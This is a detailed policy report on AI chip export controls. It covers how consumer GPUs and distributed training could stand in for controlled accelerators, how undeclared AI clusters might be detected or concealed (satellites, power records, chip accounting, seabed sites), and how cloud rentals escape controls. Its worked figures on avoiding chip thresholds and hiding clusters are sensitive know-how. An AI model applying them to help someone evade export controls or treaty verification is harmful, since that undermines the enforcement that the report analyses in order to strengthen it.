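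Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* describes a loophole that would exist without the density limit: a designer could divide a fast chip into several slow ones. A quarter of an H100 would have about 3,950 TPP, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19. However, the density limits don't apply below 1,600 TPP, so a data-centre chip just under that level escapes control at any density. Ten of them would equal an H100 on paper.

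The rules are looser for consumer cards. If a company does not design or market a chip for data centres, neither measure restricts the chip until it reaches 4,800 TPP. Above that, the exporter can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, though BIS can refuse its use. BIS introduced the exception and the consumer exemption in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

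| Nvidia product | Market | TPP | Density | Status for China under these limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centre | 15,800 | 19 | Needs a licence |
| L40S | Data centre | 5,860 | 9.6 | Needs a licence |
| L4 | Data centre | 1,936 | 6.6 | Needs a licence because of its density |
| H20 | Data centre | 2,370 | 2.9 | Below every line, though Washington imposed a separate licence requirement in April 2025 |
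| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | 8.9 | Needs a licence or the exception |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,280 | 8.7 | Needs a licence or the exception |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | Just under 4,800 | Under 8 | Free to export |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market, and the card's TPP keeps it outside the controls (PC Gamer, *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*). The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same die design, so their legal treatment differs largely because of how Nvidia sells them.

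### How many gaming cards equal 1,000 H100s

None of these limits depends on the size of the order. Ten thousand cards of 4,700 TPP each total 47 million TPP, almost four times the threshold at which the November 2026 rule restricts remote access. But that rule covers computing that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, not cards that a Chinese company buys for itself.

The number of RTX 4090s needed to replace 1,000 H100s depends on what the buyer wants to match:

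| Quantity | One H100 | One RTX 4090 | RTX 4090s to match 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 5,280 | 3,000 |
| Usual 16-bit training speed, trillion operations a second | 990 | 165 | 6,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB | 3,300 |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 1,010 GB/s | 3,300 |

TPP overstates the gaming card's training performance because it counts a chip's fastest mode. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. An H100 does this at full speed, while an RTX 4090 does it at half its full speed. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates a smaller gap, with data-centre GPUs training large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035.

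At the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, even 6,000 cards would cost $9.6 million, compared with about $30 million for 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The 4090s would use more electricity, up to 2.7 megawatts compared with 0.7 for the H100s, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

More chips also mean more failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, assumes that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, 1,000 chips have a failure about every nine hours and 6,000 have one every hour and a half. In an ordinary training run, a single failure can stop every chip. In the paper's simulation of 150,000 chips, splitting them into 16 groups that do not wait for each other raised the share of useful work from 88% to 99%. Failures are therefore manageable, and the slow links between gaming cards are a bigger problem. An H100 exchanges data with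 its neighbours at up to 900 GB a second, while an RTX 4090 has no such link and must send data through the computer's main board at roughly a fourteenth of that speed.

### Why training needs constant exchange

When several groups of chips train copies of one model, they repeat the same cycle:

1. Each group runs a different batch of text through its copy and measures the errors in the predictions.
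2. It works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient, which gives the change that each parameter needs.
3. The groups average their gradients, so that every copy changes in the same way.
4. They start on the next batch.

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so each cycle moves at least as much data as the model contains. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one update to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days over home internet connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The whole run of some 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

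The small memory of consumer GPUs makes this worse. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip also stores gradients and running averages, so a 24 GB card can train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Splitting a larger model across several cards adds more traffic between them to every batch.

Inference requires far less communication between chips than training does. Servers answering different users don't need to communicate, although the cards within a server do if the model is too big for one card. Holding a 671-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes 28 RTX 4090s but only nine H100s. For smaller models, the speed of text generation depends mostly on how fast the chip reads its memory, so about 3,300 RTX 4090s could do the work of 1,000 H100s.

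TPP is a poor guide to inference performance. Matching the total TPP of 1,000 H100s would take 6,700 H20s, but the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. In early 2025, IFP, a US think tank, described the H20 as a powerful inference chip that was mostly exempt from the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it meets the TPP limit and has less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

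Reinforcement learning can run partly on loosely connected hardware. Developers use it after pre-training, the main training stage, to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better attempts. Making the attempts is inference, and it can run on a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Epoch AI describes the INTELLECT-2 run, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used four times as much computing as those updating the model, so about 80% of the work could take place on loosely connected hardware.

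### How far training over slow links has come

Most current methods descend from DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. The sites then average how far their parameters have moved:

average change = (1/*M*) × sum over all *M* sites of (old parameters − new parameters)

The sites use this average to update a shared model, then begin another round. Exchanging data once every *H* steps cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*, and the 2023 experiments used values of *H* up to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

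The loss grows if sites communicate too rarely. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight machines with slow connections. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised use of the chips from 36% to 85%, but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like dividing the available computing by 1.5. It also reports that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a central cluster if the trend continued, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

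Recent runs have used much larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's newer method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2–5 Gbps links and matched the quality of training in one data centre.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest collaborative training run across the internet. Up to 20 participants trained the model at once, each normally with eight Nvidia B200s. They compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged them every 30 steps. A typical round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits a second. The model scored about as well as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. The run is good evidence that a developer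 can divide training among many small sites. It is weak evidence that gaming cards can do the same work, because B200s are controlled data-centre chips and the eight in each server had fast links to one another.

The best evidence on gaming cards comes from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Their company, Pluralis Research, let outsiders join a 40-day training run over the internet. Of the 330 machines that contributed, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S. Pluralis split the model's layers into seven stages, and each GPU held only one. It compressed the data passing between stages about 100-fold, and GPUs holding the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters with each other every 20 steps. The run continued even though machines left 607 times.

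| Run | Parameters | Most chips at once | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 160 B200s | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 100 mixed GPUs | 3 × 10^22 |

Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of peak speed as a comparable H100 cluster. Its GPUs had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s, so at that efficiency they did the work of about 25. Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time and ran more than 40 of its own. Only its own machines handled the first and last stages, which had 30% of the total capacity. The model's errors ended up only slightly higher than in a reference run on a reliable cluster, though Pluralis ran the reference for less than half as long. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it doesn't show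 how much compression reduced quality, because both runs used the same compression.

If 3,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. GPUs in the stages run mostly by outsiders reached about 20% of their peak speed, and at that rate it would take roughly 36,000 RTX 4090s to finish the job in the same time. A company that put its cards in one building with a good network might reach 40% and need about 18,000. Spreading the cards out makes them harder to find, but it could double the number an evader needs.

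Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to remain behind the largest developers for the rest of this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much computing power as models such as xAI's Grok 4, though they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI sees volunteers' limited computing power, more than slow connections, as the main obstacle. That obstacle would matter less to a government or large company, which could buy the GPUs.

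### Gaming cards in AI servers

IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI by adding memory or changing their shape to suit data centres. Doubling an RTX 4090's memory to 48 GB would halve the number of cards needed to hold a model. Making cards thinner, with a different cooler, lets a builder fit more into a server. IAPS also cites reports of Chinese resellers stockpiling such cards, and concludes that buyers probably use them for small and medium AI jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs for training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Neither source documents a cluster of thousands of gaming GPUs.

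Before GPT-5 was released, IAPS forecast that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. It expected this to be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the leading developers. The stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. A Chinese developer with access to Huawei accelerators, licensed H200s or a foreign cloud has little reason to spend engineers' time on thousands of consumer GPUs. They are more attractive to a smaller company that wants to serve an existing model, adapt one, or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

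### What might reveal such a cluster

Bulk orders are the most obvious sign. IAPS suggests that BIS refuse the licence exception to blacklisted companies and make exporters investigate their customers before using it. These measures would cover the RTX 4090 and 5090 but not the 4090D, which exporters can ship without the exception. A buyer could also collect 6,000 cards from many shops and resellers, none of which would see an unusual order. IAPS also suggests that manufacturers void the warranty on consumer cards used in data centres, but a workshop that replaces a card's memory has probably voided the warranty already.

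A threshold on total capacity would catch clusters that a per-chip limit misses, if it counts consumer cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis and call for further research on whether they could be used to break an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would exempt non-AI chips, and perhaps also small sites, but warns that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to rule out large scattered collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centres. A high threshold may miss scattered chips even when their capacity is added together. The roughly 160 B200s used to train Covenant-72B had a combined TPP of about 5.8 million, less than half the limit in the November 2026 rule.

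A cluster of gaming GPUs is easier to detect from its electricity use than an equally fast H100 cluster, because the gaming GPUs need about four times as much power. But 6,000 RTX 4090s would still draw well under the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable, and an owner could divide them among several buildings.

Some researchers propose capping the speed of links between groups of AI chips at a level that would allow inference but not training. The cap would not affect gaming cards already in use. It would also have to be very low to stop methods like those used to train Covenant-72B, whose participants used ordinary internet connections.

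### The cost to ordinary buyers

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules that cover only those chips therefore affect few people, while rules for gaming cards would affect gamers, film studios, universities and small software companies. To keep a register of owners, regulators would have to track cards through private second-hand sales. A ban on connecting many cards would restrict legitimate laboratories that cannot afford H100s.

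IAPS recommends that BIS keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, because chip designers could work around every technical definition IAPS knows of. Under its proposal, BIS would refuse the consumer exception to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. Manufacturers could help by making the two kinds of chip more different, as Nvidia has done by limiting the AI performance of some consumer cards. This approach would spare most buyers, though small laboratories would lose some of the cheap computing they rely on. The case for going further depends on China's other sources of chips. If enforcers closed off smuggling and foreign clouds while Chinese factories still produced too few accelerators, gaming cards would become much more valuable to evaders.

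## Can an undeclared AI cluster be found?

Outside observers can usually find a site with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody has tried to hide it, because its cooling equipment is visible from above. A site a tenth of that size looks like an ordinary commercial building, and a determined government might conceal even a large one. Analysts can also compare the number of chips produced with the number they can trace to owners, but the margin of error is far larger than the number of chips needed to violate most of the proposed agreements.

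### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems. Enforcers must stop monitored facilities from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips outside them. For each problem, they look for a "breaking point", the size of facility at which a method stops working.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks, overseeing known chips and new chips, to stay manageable as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole facility. New chips come from a few plants that inspectors could watch or even close. Hidden chips become harder to find because smaller sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect this third task to fail first. They do not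 recommend that researchers concentrate on it, however, since progress may be easier on the other two.

### What cameras show from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres lists features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. With sharp images, analysts can also estimate a data centre's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

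The method also works in countries that don't publish such permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But Epoch AI was measuring a site it already knew about, which is easier than searching a country for an unknown one.

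Thermal cameras record heat, so they can help show whether a site is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu can record activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for concealed data centres. But steelworks and cement kilns also give off heat, so an analyst needs other evidence to identify the source.

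Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

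Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but not clusters of 1,000. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a hundred fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd, because only 3% of US commercial buildings at or below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures from the side, which might help detect clusters of 1,000, but they need access to the country's airspace.

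The 10 MW limit for satellite detection comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that recognises data centres, and it found every one above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Even a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

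A national search would need a low false-positive rate as well as a high detection rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report this rate for Clymer's program. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

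Some large sites may be harder to spot than the test suggests. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Such a building probably draws well over 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

### Electricity records and paper trails

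AI chips need a lot of electricity, and a busy cluster needs it day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility company could search its records for customers with a high, steady load. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, points out that satellite images also show the transmission lines that supply large sites. It proposes sending an inspector to investigate any unexplained load.

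Investigators may have to account for many large electricity loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. At a threshold of 1 MW, the search would also turn up hospitals, cold stores and large supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

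Electricity records are more useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a small warehouse but uses as much power as a factory deserves a visit, though neither fact would stand out alone.

National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal an undeclared AI cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for discrepancies in energy use, as economists did when they compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth. But a 10 MW site uses less than 0.1 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.001% of China's electricity consumption.

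Construction can leave records before a site uses any power. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity, the address and the owner. Developers may conceal their identity with holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how Cleanview nevertheless compiled a list of more than 500 US projects. This method depends on local governments publishing their files, which a government building a secret cluster would not do.

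Investigators can also track purchases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring sales of the equipment needed to build and run data centres. Chillers and transformers have many other buyers, but orders for the network switches used in large AI clusters may be more revealing. One published design for 8,192 GPUs uses 292 switches. An order of that size from a company with no known data centre would be a good reason to investigate, even if the chips had been smuggled.

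### Signals, vibrations and human sources

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited help in finding an undeclared cluster. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but if they are all in one building, that traffic stays on the internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten note that outside traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and irregular, and that an owner can disconnect the cluster from outside networks.

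Other sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibration from fans and compressors. They might reveal machinery in an underground site that cameras cannot see. But someone has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site, not to search a whole country. Vibration damping could also defeat them.

People can reveal a site of any size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues consider it more dependable than satellite images, which only supplement their main layers of verification. They caution that a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

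A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if it involves many people. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. In practice, these chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten all of them at once. Human sources are therefore likely to work best against companies and large projects. An intelligence agency may be unable to show other countries how it learned of a site, which makes its evidence harder to use in a dispute.

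### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach starts from the factories. If enforcers know how many chips the world has produced and who owns most of them, the remainder limits how many anyone could be hiding:

untraced chips = chips produced − chips traced to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, leaving 4.5 million. It attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder and leave about a million chips untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

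The 20.2 million figure appears to measure capacity in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be far fewer than a million chips.

"Traced" also overstates how the ownership figures were produced, because nobody followed the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the figures come from chip companies' revenue, analysts' estimates and buyers' capital spending. The range for Google's own TPU chips alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That spread of 1.4 million is 140 times the size of a hidden cluster of 10,000, which would be 0.05% of the world's total.

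Most untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies (such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda), the US national laboratories, and businesses that run their own models. The category also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, which accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Many chips may not have been running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

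Some untraced chips, though, were smuggled into China. Epoch AI's standard figure for Chinese ownership excludes these chips, and its separate median estimate for them was 660,000 H100-equivalents. The global sales total must include them, perhaps under "Other" or under the name of the company that first bought them.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. According to a 2025 Epoch AI figure cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, known large sites held 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has since found many more sites, and by 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 96 sites. Most of the other 54% isn't hidden. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up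 to a significant amount of computing.

An international agreement could improve the accounting by requiring manufacturers to hand over sales records with serial numbers and letting inspectors check owners' chip stocks. Even then, a 0.1% error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 20,000. The method could rule out a hidden fleet as large as a leading developer's and help identify sellers or buyers to investigate, but it could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

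### What a hidden site could compute

Ten thousand H100s are enough to break several of the proposed agreements. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, over 90 days, they would perform:

10,000 × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The same calculation gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need for larger and smaller runs:

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
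|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Two proposed agreements, one by Anthony Aguirre and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP. Satellites could probably find an undisguised site before it had time to break that limit. But both agreements would also require a licence for runs from 10^25 FLOP, which a site of 10,000 H100s could reach in a month. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP.

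The 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is even harder to enforce, because 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Their agreement would also prohibit post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s in a single container could reach in a month.

A run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can still produce a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in ten months, or in about half that time if it trained with 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency.

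The comparison leaves out the computing that developers use to discover how to train such a model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have 0.6% of that capacity, so its owner would find it much easier to repeat a known method, perhaps a stolen or published one, than to invent a better one.

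Detection will also become harder as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold four times as much computing capacity. The equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need only about 2.5 MW, less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Better algorithms also make detection harder, because an agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep covering equally dangerous models.

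### When the owner hides the site

These breaking points all assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding an actively concealed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at finding one of 10,000. They say that the subject needs more research and that the range of what is possible is very uncertain.

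Whether an undeclared cluster can be found depends largely on who is hiding it. A company hiding one from its own government still has to deal with that government's power utilities, building inspectors and police. If the government itself is hiding the cluster, foreign enforcers may lose access to electricity records and airspace, and the people who would normally answer their questions may be part of the project. The enforcers would then have to rely mainly on satellites, defectors and their own intelligence agencies.

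A government could also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Private power plants are also becoming more common at ordinary data centres, so finding one is weaker evidence of a secret cluster. A large site would still need a way to remove its heat, even underground or inside a factory.

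The sea could absorb that heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Existing underwater data centres are sealed capsules connected to the shore by cable. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in one such capsule off Orkney, Scotland, for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. The capsule drew only 240 kW. Teague and colleagues think a large cluster would need 150 MW, the power draw of more than 600 such capsules.

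They find that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Staff could not enter a sealed capsule to reseat a cable or clean an optical connector, as they can in a normal building. A state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

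Once the capsules were running, thermal cameras would probably not detect them outside shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to detect. Building the capsules takes the same kind of shipyard as building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables, and most of them broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues therefore think a disguised or underground site on land is more likely.

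Secret sites on land are also easier to detect during construction, because builders must clear ground or remove earth and bring in heavy equipment. A government can avoid some of this work by hiding chips in an existing building, including a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors could compare such a building with its declared design to find secret rooms, or look for undeclared chips in areas that supposedly contain none. An owner could also divide the chips among many smaller sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers this possibility a reason to design rules that cover distributed training.

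### Chips that cannot report themselves

Location checks would not reveal a building full of existing chips that lack the location-check function, because a verifier notices a missing reply only from chips it expects to hear from.

Location reporting could still narrow the search. If every new accelerator had to report its location from delivery, investigators could subtract the number of chips reporting from the number produced and look for the rest. New chips would also soon outnumber the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

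But the old chips would remain useful for years. If 10,000 hidden H100s failed at 0.45% a year, the rate one US supercomputing centre recorded, the owner would lose about 45 a year. The cluster could keep exceeding a limit of 10^25 FLOP every month unless someone reported it or an inspector found the building.

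## Can a cloud provider tell who is really renting its chips?

A cloud provider can find out which company signed a rental contract, who owns that company and who pays the bill. It often can't tell whether the company uses the chips itself or passes them on to somebody else. Until November 2026 most providers had little legal reason to ask, because US export rules let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy. BIS now requires a licence for such rentals above a certain capacity, so enforcement depends heavily on how well providers know their customers.

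### Why a rented chip passes the other checks

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imports 1,000 H100s, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to an AI developer in Shanghai. The shipping papers are accurate. An inspector would find every server in its rack, and location checks would show each chip in the right place, so Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool would not flag anything. The developer sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is a 140 GB file that takes about 20 minutes to download at 1 Gbps.

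If the developer had set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy the same servers, the exporter would have needed a licence. BIS repeated this in June 2026 (*BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*). Licence applications for such buyers face a presumption of denial, even when the buyers are outside China (Federal Register, 2026). Renting, however, needed no licence under BIS's 2009 advice, with the main exception being military uses. BIS warned in May 2025 that a licence could be needed if a provider knew its Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

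### Who has been renting

Some Chinese organisations rented chips openly. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, bought through an intermediary, to use A100s and H100s. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips at a data centre in Jakarta. Both rentals were lawful at the time, provided they served no prohibited military purpose.

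The legal position of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that dominated Huang's Senate hearing, is less clear. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names Megaspeed and another company, Aolani, as buyers of Blackwell servers in Malaysia that sell AI cloud services to Alibaba. Those services were generally legal before the November rule, but moving the servers to China would have been illegal. The Justice Department is investigating whether that happened.

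On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore with business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS can make this judgment about risk without proving a violation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

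Chinese-owned companies also buy chips inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026, identified two, including RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after incorporating, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). This year it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

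Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic, and a domestic sale needs no export licence. Kommersant notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of anything. The whisky importer is an odd customer for such a lease, but that does not prove there was a hidden Chinese tenant.

The other company is Aivres, a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but Aivres is not. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, including those that went to Megaspeed and Aolani. Such exports generally needed no licence at the time if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the exporter didn't know of a forbidden use. Faisal adds that the CBS report does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

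### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS attached the new control, § 744.24 of the export regulations, to the chips and did not make renting itself an export. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to supply covered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP (the rules' measure of computing speed), equal to about 760 H100s. Covered companies are those from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese subsidiary that wants to own the chips.

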